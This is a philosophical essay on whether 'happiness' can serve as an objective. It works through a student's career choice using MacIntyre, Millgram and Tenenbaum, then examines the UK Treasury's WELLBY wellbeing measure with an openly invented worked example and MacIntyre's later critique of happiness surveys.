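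In *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?* (1998), Crifasi replies to Wiggins and defends a highest end more definite than this. But he allows for what he calls "situational appreciation", because circumstances can affect how a person achieves even a definite end, or prevent her from achieving it.

This is a believable picture of a wise person, but accepting it means granting much of the critic's point. If Ana uses her judgement to choose nursing, she is guided mostly by that judgement. Someone with poor judgement won't learn much from being told to aim at eudaimonia.

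Richardson can reply that all of Ana's ends together pick out the specification, rather than any single one. He admits that his examples raise a suspicion of circularity, since the people in them start with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments. Any appeal to coherence has to start from commitments the person already has. This is a serious fault only if the person can never revise those commitments, and Ana can revise hers, since she had told herself to practise every day and then stopped practising on Sundays.

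Broadie's argument also doesn't rule out coherence as a form of reasoning, because it shows only that the broad end doesn't entail the narrow one. A detective can reason to a conclusion that his evidence doesn't entail. Millgram gives the example of someone who thinks over several hazy memories of the previous day and suddenly realises exactly what an acquaintance is up to. Millgram thinks Broadie's premise may still be defensible, though. Good reasoning also doesn't have to lead to a single answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, the norms of practical thinking permit some pathways and exclude others, without prescribing just one.

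But coherence isn't enough. In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Sergio Tenenbaum (2023) describes two cowards, Sticker and Shifter, who set off to find the Holy Grail and learn that a murderous rabbit guards the way. Sticker keeps his end but spends his life taking a few steps forward and running back. Shifter decides that she never needed the Grail and goes home. Shifter's behaviour fits her ends, unlike Sticker's, but Tenenbaum thinks she still falls short of ideal rationality because cowardice limits which ends she can pursue. If Ana gives up the violin because she is afraid of auditions, and then specifies happiness as useful work near home, she has the same failing as Shifter, even if her new ends fit together.

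She can at least check whether she is deceiving herself by applying the specification to other decisions. If happiness really means useful work near home, that should affect whether she spends the summer at a local care home or at a festival abroad. If she mentions this meaning only when someone brings up the audition, Kolnai's charge of self-deception is right in her case.

Bioethicists who prefer to balance competing values object that balancing shows the reasoning behind a decision more clearly than specification does. Ana does seem to have weighed weekly visits against a musical career, and her specification only records the result. The record is still useful, because her uncle can challenge it by pointing out that her grandmother would rather she became a violinist and phoned instead of visiting. Ana can also apply the same clause next year without starting again.

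Happiness can exclude some specifications and leave several, so the dilemma is wrong to assume that it either picks out one or contributes nothing. It excludes "Be happy by earning as much as possible, however wretched it makes you", which isn't a specification of happiness at all. The instruction to be happy also requires Ana to consider her ends together and over her whole life, which "pass your exams" does not. But she still has at least two coherent specifications left, and she has to decide between them out of love for her grandmother or ambition. So the critic is right that happiness doesn't settle the choice in favor of nursing. The specified end does guide her, but most of its content comes from something other than the idea of happiness.

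### Pleasure as a sign

Millgram thinks Ana can use experience to get the premise that Broadie asked for. He imagines wondering whether an evening with Mummenschanz, a troupe who mime inanimate objects, would count as entertaining. A friend's description doesn't settle it, but he can buy a ticket and find out, or ask someone who has been. He then has a premise about what entertains him that he didn't infer from another premise of the same kind, so the regress stops.

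His account of pleasure explains how this is possible. I can check my belief that there is milk in the refrigerator by opening the door. I see the milk rather than infer that it is there, and I have a feeling of conviction that would be hard to argue me out of. Millgram thinks pleasure plays the same part in practical reasoning. It is a judgement, made during an experience and without inference, that what one is experiencing is desirable. He calls this a feeling but not a sensation, because a person can fail to notice it, just as someone can be depressed without realising it.

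His main example is Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after office plants. She tried to save a tree that had lost almost all its leaves because a replacement would have been expensive. She was thrilled when it recovered, and discovered that she wanted to work at bringing living things back to health. Another woman, whom he calls Pat, supported a dancing career in New York by waiting tables. She went from job to job, fought with her bosses and cried constantly. On the first day of yet another job, she left before taking an order. Pat distinguished between giving up waitressing because it was painful and giving it up to avoid pain. She took her misery as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing.

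Millgram thinks hedonists mistake pleasure, which is a sign that something is worth wanting, for the goal itself. Similarly, people who investigate something usually gain conviction, but their goal is the truth. Someone who wanted conviction for its own sake could seek out persuasive people and let them convince her of things, but this wouldn't work for long, because she would know why she was listening. Millgram thinks pleasures become hollow in the same way once a person believes they no longer indicate anything worth wanting.

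That seems right about Michelle, who wouldn't have cared about the tree if she had only wanted the thrill. The account fits simple pleasures less naturally. Millgram has to say that a man who wants chocolate cake strictly wants certain sensations, which he will find desirable when he has them, rather than the pleasure. Millgram admits that the account is somewhat forced.

On this account, a good day on a ward gives Ana evidence about nursing rather than a quantity to enter in a table. She has to ask how reliable that evidence is, since she may have enjoyed the day because the ward sister was funny or because everything was new. She should also give more weight to a month than to a day. The encyclopedia's entry on moral reasoning suggests that perhaps nobody can reason adequately about how to repair a stone wall without starting to repair it. Ana may likewise have to try nursing before she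 can reason adequately about some of her questions.

The comparison with observation works less well when the experience changes the observer. Two people who look in the refrigerator should both see the milk, but they may disagree about whether nursing is pleasant. Millgram replies that different things are desirable for different people, so two people's pleasures can differ and both be accurate. He adds that people can educate their tastes, and that knowing a painting's merits may help someone enjoy it more.

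But whichever training Ana chooses will shape what she enjoys, so she can't use pleasure to choose between them. Pleasure is more useful for ruling options out. If she still dreads the ward after a fair trial, she has good reason to doubt that nursing belongs in her specification.

### Ends that are good enough

Ana's end will stay partly open however carefully she specifies it. Tenenbaum thinks this is true of nearly all our ends. Someone who sets out to write a book hasn't settled exactly how long or how good it must be, or when she must finish it. She achieves her end if she writes an acceptable book, and many different books would be acceptable. Two pages wouldn't be enough, but she doesn't have to write the best book she can.

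*Acting and satisficing* begins its defence of "good enough" with a man who buys a pair of shoes in the second shop he visits. A friend tells him that Toronto has dozens more shops, one of which probably sells nicer shoes for less. Keeping the pair he has still seems perfectly rational. But suppose he is selling a house, and a buyer writes down offers of $150,000 and $160,000 and lets him choose. He can't defend taking the lower offer by saying that it is good enough.

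An indeterminate end can rank outcomes as well as separate acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. In the *Precis*, Tenenbaum says that most ends have such an internal ranking. If nothing else is at stake, someone building a house should use bricks instead of straw, even if a straw house would be acceptable. But these rankings don't compare options that serve different ends. The end of playing well ranks one conservatoire above another, and the end of caring for patients ranks one hospital above another, but neither ranks the conservatoire against the hospital.

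Tenenbaum allows two kinds of comparison between options that involve several ends. One option may serve every end better, as when one of two hikes is more beautiful, quieter and better exercise. Or the person may have a further end of giving one thing priority, as when a parent stops watching an important football match because his child is upset. Otherwise, a person whose ends conflict has to revise at least one of them, and Tenenbaum's theory doesn't specify which. He imagines a devoted singer who discovers marathon running and finds she can't hold a note while training. She may give up either activity, or settle for doing both less well.

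By "the end of happiness" he means the end of pursuing all our ends well. It gives a person reason to look after her health, money and talents, because these help with almost anything she might want to do. But like happiness in Rawls's sense, it is compatible with success in either career, so it doesn't determine which training Ana should choose.

Indeterminate ends also create a problem of timing. Suppose I am baking a cake and stop to listen to the radio. At any moment, another second of listening will make no difference to the cake, but if I keep listening there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that I am permitted to keep listening at each moment but must stop at some point. A person can therefore be irrational over an afternoon without being irrational at any moment in it. Andreou (2023), in a comment on Tenenbaum's book, singles out this idea as needing more examination, along with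 the idea that rational people often look for acceptable outcomes instead of the best ones.

Ana has the same problem with "keep playing chamber music". Missing any one evening would not stop her from being a musician, but missing three years of them would. Tenenbaum suggests that people deal with this by adopting intermediate policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week. Ana could decide to play every Thursday. A strict policy is harder to evade but may keep her from accepting a good invitation.

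Tenenbaum (2024) argues in *The Hardness of the Practical Might* that even if both trainings are acceptable, Ana often can't stop deliberating and toss a coin. He imagines Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues about early retirement and has always concluded that neither option was better. It would be bizarre for her to make her own decision based on that record, without considering what she wanted to retire for.

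His explanation is that whether a choice is justified depends on the person's reason for making it. Suppose Mary retires so that she can live near her family in Minnesota and still have enough to live on. If her university would have let her work from Minnesota, she could have lived near her family and had more money, so her reasons favoured keeping her job. If she had retired to write a novel, her choice might have been justified.

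Similarly, Ana may know that nursing is an acceptable career and still choose it for a bad reason. If all she wants from it is to see her grandmother and make music every day, a violin course in her own town would serve both ends better. She needs a fairly specific end to find this out, though a less specific one would be enough to show that both careers are acceptable.

### Kindness, courage and justice

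Perhaps Ana should drop the word "happiness" and ask which training would be kind, courageous or just, since these words rule out much more than "good" does. Philosophers disagree about how such words combine description and evaluation. Some think that "courageous" describes a person as facing danger for something worthwhile and then adds approval. Others think that nobody could apply the word correctly to new cases without understanding why people admire courage.

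In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell, who holds the second view, describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. He counts this sensitivity as knowledge and compares it to perception. A kind person needn't think of what she does as kind, or even have the concept of kindness, and may see it only as "the thing to do". If McDowell is right, "be kind" will help a student nurse most when she has already learned to notice that a silent patient is frightened. As with Wiggins's reply, the guidance comes largely from what the person can notice.

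Even for someone with this sensitivity, the words can support different options. Courage might support the violin, because the career is risky and Ana is afraid of failing at it. Kindness might support nursing. Justice might also support the violin, if her parents paid for ten years of lessons while her brother went without, and she promised to make good use of the lessons. Each word gives her a reason, but she can't use any of the three to rank the others.

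Kindness doesn't clearly require Ana to nurse, either. Tenenbaum discusses the view that everyone must have other people's well-being among their important ends. A man who helps at a soup kitchen on Wednesdays may still join a football league that plays that day and help somewhere else on another day. In the same way, Ana could be a kind violinist. These words give her more guidance on how to nurse or play than on which to choose.

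When an obligation to someone else is unclear, the people involved can sometimes specify it together. Cruft (2023), in *Moral powers and the moral community*, describes Richardson's later view of how this can create new moral norms. Two people work out how one of them should respect an indeterminate right of the other's, then others come to accept their solution, and finally the moral community as a whole ratifies it. Ana and her grandmother could begin this process by agreeing, for example, that the promise "I'll look after you" means Sunday lunch and help with the shopping. But Ana cannot use this method to settle what her own happiness consists in, because no other person holds the kind of claim it requires.

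Some philosophers return to the broad term to deal with conflicts between the more specific ones. Whitton, in a dissertation on eudaimonia, argues that developing virtue involves developing a unified practical understanding of what is unconditionally valuable, and that wanting to do so is a rational response to the conflicts of adult life. Ana may well need this understanding, but she would have to acquire it before she could use it to decide whether courage or kindness should prevail here.

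### MacIntyre's own proposal

MacIntyre eventually offered a replacement for "happiness". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, the second half of *After Virtue* presents practices and excellence in human agency as an alternative to modern moral philosophy. He defines a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming, medicine or music. People who try to meet those standards achieve goods internal to the practice, which they can get only by taking part in it or in something very like it.

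He illustrates this with a child who learns chess because an adult pays him in sweets. While the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can. But he may come to value the particular skill and imagination that chess requires, and if he cheats to get those, he defeats only himself. The sweets are an external good, since he could have got them in many other ways.

Internal goods are much more definite than happiness in the broad sense. A violin student who plays flat is out of tune even if she prefers the sound. A practice therefore has standards for ranking performances that don't depend on the performer's preferences. Those standards, which other people have tested over a long time, also shape her desires, so she isn't just conditioning herself to like whatever she is doing.

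These standards help Ana only after she has chosen a practice. MacIntyre says that people without experience of a practice are not competent to judge its internal goods. At 18, Ana can judge music better than nursing, because she has played the violin for years and has never worked on a ward. If she picked the goods she understood best, she would favour the violin merely because she started it first.

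Practices also compete for time and effort. MacIntyre recognises this and says that without some idea of the good of a whole life, a life will contain too many conflicts and too much arbitrariness. He compares a human life to a quest, and concludes provisionally that the good life for man is the life spent seeking the good life for man. This conclusion is hardly more definite than "Pursue happiness!", since Ana could seek the good life on a ward or in an orchestra.

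MacIntyre would answer that Ana doesn't seek her good alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks of people's own goods as components of the common goods of their communities. If Ana's town has four quartets and can't staff its hospital, she may have a reason to become a nurse that doesn't depend on what she currently wants. That would guide her choice, but the guidance comes from what her town needs. If it needed neither nurses nor violinists, she would be no closer to choosing.

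### Stating the objective

Ana could write her objective like this: "For the next ten years, do skilled work with other people, earn my own living by 25, see my grandmother every week, and play chamber music most weeks. If I can't do all of these, the visits come first and the music last. Look at this again after a year on the wards."

She has written it for choosing a training and the jobs that follow, and it would be a poor guide to smaller choices, such as whether to go to a concert or on a hike. The hike isn't skilled work, but that is no reason to reject it. For such choices she can use her present desires, or even Bentham's sum of pleasures and pains.

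Ana also has to settle whose desires count, and at what time. The objective mostly records what she wants at 18, though it mentions her grandmother, who should probably have a say in the visits. Ana's later desires are harder to account for, because the training will help to form them. Suppose after five years as a nurse she no longer cares about chamber music. She might have lost interest while playing every Thursday, or stopped playing because of her shifts and then stopped missing it. She could decide now to accept the first kind of change and be suspicious of the second. Someone else might accept different changes, but if she doesn't distinguish between them at all, any later contentment will seem to prove that she chose well.

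Ana's objective includes a sentence about what comes first because its parts will conflict. Without that sentence, a hospital that offered her night shifts every Thursday would leave her as undecided as before. She doesn't have to rank everything. She could put the visits first until she has made one that week, and treat any reasonable amount of music as enough. But if she gives two ends neither a priority nor an acceptable minimum, she will probably have to choose between them each time they conflict.

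None of these sentences contains the word "happy", so Ana might wonder whether she still needs it. Suppose that after two years she has met every condition and dreads going to work. She wrote the objective as an account of what would make her happy, so she can see that it is wrong. If she had been aiming only at the objective, she would have nothing to correct. She would know that she had to change or add a clause, but she would still have to find out which one. Millgram gives happiness a similar role when he compares it to Kant's regulative ideals. He says people have to act on the assumption that their central goals can fit together into one life, although the goals may turn out not to fit.

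## Happiness as an objective for public bodies

Ana can rewrite her objective if it doesn't make her happy, but a government that aims at public happiness is choosing for millions of people who disagree about what to count. MacIntyre said that "Pursue happiness!" is as empty for the greatest number as for one person, but he makes an important concession in the next paragraphs of *A Short History of Ethics*.

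Mill said that the principle of utility applies only where we can tell which action would produce more happiness. MacIntyre thinks this admission is more damaging than Mill realised, because people must then use some other criterion in all other cases. But he accepts that utilitarians who talk about the greatest happiness often mean something quite specific, the public welfare. This goal suits the institutions that interested Bentham, who was prepared to suggest the exact size of prison beds. For hospitals, prisons and penal codes, MacIntyre says, we have "obvious and established criteria for faring well or ill". Officials can ask whether a measure will reduce illness, or whether a new penalty will make a crime rarer, and get a crude but adequate answer.

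But he then says that no version of the principle of utility can guide a choice between spending money on health services and spending it on penal reform. He doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that illness and crime have separate signs. Fewer cases of pneumonia and fewer burglaries are both improvements, but an official can't use these signs to work out how many burglaries are as bad as one case of pneumonia.

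Governments now ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The answers seem to provide a single measure for both patients and prisoners, since either group can answer the same question.

### A point of satisfaction for a year

Each year Britain's Office for National Statistics asks roughly 300,000 adults, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how officials can turn such answers into a unit called the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year. A scheme that raises two people's life satisfaction by half a point each for a year produces one WELLBY.

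Researchers compare the satisfaction of people affected by a scheme with that of similar people who weren't, ideally in a randomised trial. They don't ask people how much the scheme has improved their lives, because the question would draw too much attention to the scheme. Officials can then convert any difference in satisfaction into money at £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

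This is still the official method. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's general manual for assessing spending proposals, defines the WELLBY in the same way and refers officials to the separate wellbeing guidance for its value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that an MP asked the Chancellor in June whether she planned to update that guidance. She cited the 2021 text and didn't announce a new one.

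Suppose a region has £2 million, enough for one of two schemes. The health scheme would give 1,000 people with back pain faster treatment, and trials suggest it would raise their life satisfaction by 0.3 for two years. The prison scheme would give 200 prisoners workshop training and longer family visits, and would raise their satisfaction by 1.0 for two years. All these figures are invented.

Health: 1,000 × 0.3 × 2 = 600 WELLBYs

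Prison: 200 × 1.0 × 2 = 400 WELLBYs

At £13,000 per WELLBY, the health scheme's gain is worth £7.8 million and the other scheme's £5.2 million. The health scheme would rank higher at any other price too, since the same price multiplies both totals. A career prison official would get the same answer as a career hospital official. The measure therefore ranks the two schemes on grounds other than the chooser's preference, which MacIntyre said no version of the principle of utility could do. He could still reply that the astrologer's advice ranked Ana's options too. Whether the WELLBY is any better depends on the assumptions behind the calculation.

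### What the ranking assumes

The sum treats every step on the scale as equal. HM Treasury acknowledges that studies of this kind typically assume that going from 3 to 4 benefits a person as much as going from 7 to 8. Suppose the patients start at 7 and the prisoners at 3. If a point at the prisoners' level were worth more than one and a half points at the patients' level, the prison scheme would provide the greater benefit.

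Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, provide some indirect support for treating the steps on a feelings scale as equal. They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over several decades. The lower people rated their feelings about a job, a home or a partner, the more likely they were to leave later, and the relationship was roughly a straight line. We would expect this if the steps were about equal and people left in proportion to how bad they felt. But people may not leave in that proportion, and prisoners can't leave.

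Even if the steps on the scale are equal, an official may think that people at 3 have a stronger claim to help than people at 7. The Green Book's formula allows a similar weighting for money, so officials may count an extra pound for a group on half the median income as worth about two and a half times a pound for a group on the median. HM Treasury gives a WELLBY the same value for everyone, so a point for a miserable person counts the same as a point for a contented one. Whether it should is a question about fairness that can't be settled by improving the survey.

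The sum also assumes that different people use the scale in similar ways. Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz, Kimball and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They gave about 3,350 online respondents calibration questions, which have the same correct answer for everyone, such as how dark a shape on the screen is. If one person rates the same shape much higher than another, they are probably using the scale differently. They found substantial differences in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed the results of some standard analyses of wellbeing but not others.

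Some differences in how people use the scale would not affect our comparison. A patient who always answers a point higher than other people would do so both before and after treatment, so the measured change would be the same. It matters more if one group compresses its answers toward the middle of the scale. If a rise of 1.0 reported by a prisoner corresponds to 1.6 on the scale as patients use it, the prison scheme's total becomes 640, which is higher than the health scheme's. If the patients compress their answers instead, the health scheme's lead grows.

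Officials could ask both groups calibration questions, but they would start with very little information about prisoners. The survey behind the national figures leaves out people in prisons and care homes. HM Treasury also advises against comparing answers given by telephone with answers given face to face, because the method affects what people say. For this reason alone, comparing patients telephoned at home with prisoners interviewed in a visiting room would be unreliable.

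People may also change how they use the scale. Fabian (2022), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis*, argues that the life a person pictures as a 10 can change over time. A new prisoner may compare his life with the one he had outside, and a year later with the lives of the other men on his wing. His score could rise even though he is no more satisfied. If he had instead got used to prison, his feelings would really have changed, but the score alone doesn't show which has happened. A comparison group of other prisoners would help, provided the scheme itself didn't change the standard prisoners used.

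Finally, the result depends on which question officials choose. The Office for National Statistics also asks people how happy they felt yesterday. If the family visits improve the prisoners' mood more than their satisfaction with life, and the treatment does the reverse for the patients, using this question would make the visits look better relative to the treatment than using the life satisfaction question would.

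| Question | Health scheme | Prison scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 1,000 × 0.3 × 2 = 600 | 200 × 1.0 × 2 = 400 |
| Happiness yesterday | 1,000 × 0.15 × 2 = 300 | 200 × 0.9 × 2 = 360 |

HM Treasury mainly uses life satisfaction, partly because so many studies have measured it. It adds that many analysts prefer this measure because it combines people's emotions with their judgement of how well their lives measure up to their goals. These reasons are sensible, but Bentham would presumably have chosen the question about how happy people felt yesterday. "Happiness" could mean either, so officials have to decide which they mean before they can measure it.

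The measure can still rule out a scheme that does far less good for the same money, even if it is unreliable when the totals are close. In our example, the health scheme's total is only one and a half times its rival's, so a modest error could reverse the ranking. If the totals had been 4,000 and 400, the health scheme would have won under almost any plausible correction, just as the army came last for Ana under every acceptable weighting.

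### Proposals with different objectives

HM Treasury's *Green Book* forbids the use we have just made of the figures. Officials may use summary measures of social value, such as the ratio of benefits to costs, to compare different ways of meeting the same objective. They should not use them to compare proposals with different objectives, and relieving back pain and improving prisons are different objectives. *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* likewise denies that the Treasury allocates money simply by ranking such projects by their ratios.

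This is close to MacIntyre's 1966 limit, but the reasoning differs. He thought that no version of the principle of utility could compare the two schemes. HM Treasury thinks that a single figure leaves out too much, including risks, effects on particular groups, and benefits that nobody can price. The Treasury's definition of social value includes justice and security as well as wellbeing, and the Treasury leaves decision makers responsible for balancing them.

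Officials might present the two schemes to ministers in different units. Where they already have an agreed way of pricing an effect, as they do for health and crime, HM Treasury tells them to use it. For health they count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and is worth £70,158 in 2019 prices. To convert QALYs to WELLBYs, the guidance assumes that a healthy person scores about 8 for life satisfaction, and that life at a score of 1 is no better than death. One QALY is then worth seven WELLBYs, which makes a WELLBY worth about £10,000, the bottom of the recommended range.

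The score of 1 is a judgement. A study of British respondents put it at about 2, but according to the guidance this may be too high, because more people report scores of 2 or lower than take their own lives. If the score were 2 instead of 1, a WELLBY would be worth about £11,700.

Such judgements could decide our case. A QALY leaves out some things that affect life satisfaction, so suppose that officials value the health scheme at 70 QALYs, or £4.9 million. The prison scheme's 400 WELLBYs are worth £4 million at the bottom of the range and £5.2 million at the recommended value. The health scheme is therefore worth more if officials use the bottom of the range, and the prison scheme is worth more if they use the recommended value, although the effects on patients and prisoners are the same in both cases.

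An official might try to avoid the rule about different objectives by adopting a broader objective, such as raising life satisfaction in the region. Both schemes would then be ways of meeting it. HM Treasury allows wellbeing to be a policy's direct aim, but lets officials choose by cost per WELLBY only where wellbeing captures everything the policy affects. Its example compares two support programmes for patients in deprived areas. One costs £2,000 a person, or about £3,200 per WELLBY, and the other costs £550 a person, or about £1,000 per WELLBY. Both programmes serve the same sort of people for the same purpose, so MacIntyre's concession already covers this comparison.

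Prisons have other purposes, and satisfaction is a poor measure of some of them. Suppose two million people would each be 0.001 of a point more satisfied for a year if prisons became harsher. That comes to 2,000 WELLBYs, twice as many as our two schemes put together. No survey could detect so small an effect, but if one did, the calculation would count it. MacIntyre says public happiness is a legitimate test only in a society that already upholds other standards of decent behaviour. A rule against degrading prisoners is one of those standards, and it has to limit the calculation from outside.

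### Whether people choose what would make them happier

Officials can also value an effect by asking people what they would pay for it. HM Treasury describes research for Anglian Water, a water company, on the cost of sewage flooding inside a home. The effect on life satisfaction implied a cost of £145,220 per property, while people's stated willingness to pay implied £101,500. The methods may explain part of the difference, because the first figure came from people whose homes had flooded and the second from people considering a hypothetical risk. But HM Treasury wouldn't expect the figures to match anyway, unless people's preferences aligned perfectly with maximising their own wellbeing.

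In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) investigated whether people would choose the option they thought would make them happier. They put hypothetical dilemmas to about 2,700 Americans, including people in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, students at Cornell University and a national telephone sample. One dilemma was between a job paying $80,000 that left time for seven and a half hours' sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that left time for only six. Others set family against money, or a short commute against a low rent. The researchers asked people both which option would make them happier and which they would choose.

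On average the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The rate varied from below 50% to above 95%, depending on the dilemma, the people and the wording. The disagreements followed a pattern, so they weren't just careless answers. In the dilemma about sleep, for example, people were more likely to choose the higher salary than to expect it to make them happier. The researchers also asked some respondents how the options compared in other ways. Expected happiness predicted choices best, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status also helped explain them.

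This is useful evidence about MacIntyre's 1966 claim. If "happiness" simply meant whatever people aim at, nobody could sensibly say that one job would make her happier but that she would take the other. Hundreds of respondents gave answers like that. They seem to have treated happiness as one important aim among several, so the word had not degenerated as they used it.

The same evidence is a problem for a government that uses happiness to find out what people want. Imagine that our prisoners expect longer visits to make them happier but would choose the workshop, because it would give them a sense of purpose. An official who could afford only one and went by expected happiness would pick the visits. She couldn't defend this by saying that people often mispredict what will make them happy, because these prisoners haven't made a mistake about happiness and simply want a sense of purpose more.

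Hypothetical answers are weak evidence about real decisions, so the same four researchers studied a major career decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts. The students also ranked the posts by how happy or satisfied they expected to be, and described features such as prestige. The trade-offs between features implied by the students' choices differed substantially from those implied by their expected wellbeing. Questions about life satisfaction matched the choices more closely than questions about feelings did. This gives officials who want to respect people's choices some reason to prefer the satisfaction question, though the match is imperfect.

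Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot (2014) proposed a remedy in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. They compiled a long list of aspects of wellbeing and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between options that offered more of one aspect or another. People gave a lot of weight to family, health, security, values and freedom, as well as to happiness and life satisfaction. A government could combine the aspects into an index, weighted according to such choices.

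Such an index could compare our two schemes without reducing everything to satisfaction, because it would count security and freedom separately. It resembles an inclusive end for a whole population. But the weights come from what people now prefer, so the index has the same problems as the desire-satisfaction view. If long sentences have led prisoners not to care about freedom, their answers will give it little weight.

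### MacIntyre's criticism of 2016

Happiness had become a subject for surveys and government targets by 2016, when MacIntyre attacked the idea of happiness behind them in *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity*. According to that idea, being happy means feeling pleased or satisfied with one's life, and being happier is always better. MacIntyre objects that we also need to know whether a person has good reason to be satisfied. Someone may be happy because he hasn't noticed what is wrong, and unhappiness can be justified.

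The philosopher Edward Skidelsky, reviewing the book for Commonweal in 2017, says that an anecdote about Charles de Gaulle sums up the attack. When a journalist asked de Gaulle if he was happy, he replied that he was not stupid. Similarly, a prison governor might rate his life at 9 while the men in his cells are harming themselves, and his deputy, who can't stop thinking about them, might rate hers at 4. He is doing better by these scores, but she is responding better to what is happening in the prison.

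MacIntyre's objection follows from his account of desire. According to Skidelsky, MacIntyre holds that a desire makes sense of an action only if the desire aims at some good, so we can criticise a desire when its object isn't good or is less good than something else. Skidelsky contrasts a painters' workshop in fourteenth-century Florence, where apprentices learn to want what is worth wanting in a painting, with an advertising agency, which only gives people a place to satisfy the desires they already have. A satisfaction score would record an apprentice's dissatisfaction with his clumsy drawing simply as a loss, even though the dissatisfaction is part of learning his craft.

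MacIntyre objects here that the happiness in the surveys, though fairly definite, is the wrong aim, much as Rawls objected to a definite pleasure as a person's only end. He no longer makes his complaint of fifty years earlier, that happiness is too broad to aim at.

The economist Richard Layard, a leading advocate of happiness as a goal for governments, argues in *Happiness: Lessons from a New Science* (2005) that we can explain why health or freedom matters by pointing to how people feel with and without it, but can give no further reason why happiness matters. A defender of this view can agree that the deputy should be unhappy, and reply that her unhappiness may lead her to improve the prison, and that the prisoners' gain would far exceed her loss. Likewise, the apprentice will enjoy his work more once he can draw.

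Layard's argument works for useful unhappiness, but some unhappiness seems fitting even when it does no good. A widow who felt nothing after a long and loving marriage would be spared much pain, but most of us would still think something had gone wrong. Layard's argument implies that her lack of grief was lucky, unless it later harmed her or someone else.

A more modest reply is that a government should not decide whose satisfaction is justified. Clark, Flèche, Layard and colleagues (2018), in *The Origins of Happiness*, favour the question about life satisfaction partly because it is democratic, in that people judge their own lives by whatever they think important rather than by a standard researchers choose. MacIntyre has reason to take this argument seriously, because in 1966 he criticised the Fabian socialists for treating reform as something an enlightened few arranged for everyone else.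 A ministry that gave less weight to contentment it considered unjustified would be open to the same criticism.

The modest reply supports asking people about their lives and taking the answers seriously, but not making the answers the only test of policy. LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making* describes a research project that goes further by defining the value of a policy as citizens' wellbeing, measured by their self-reported life satisfaction. MacIntyre and the researchers could both support a bereavement service that helped widows to sleep and to see their friends again. They would find it harder to agree about a cheap drug that removed grief on the day of the funeral, raised life satisfaction by more than the service did, and left the widows glad to have taken it.
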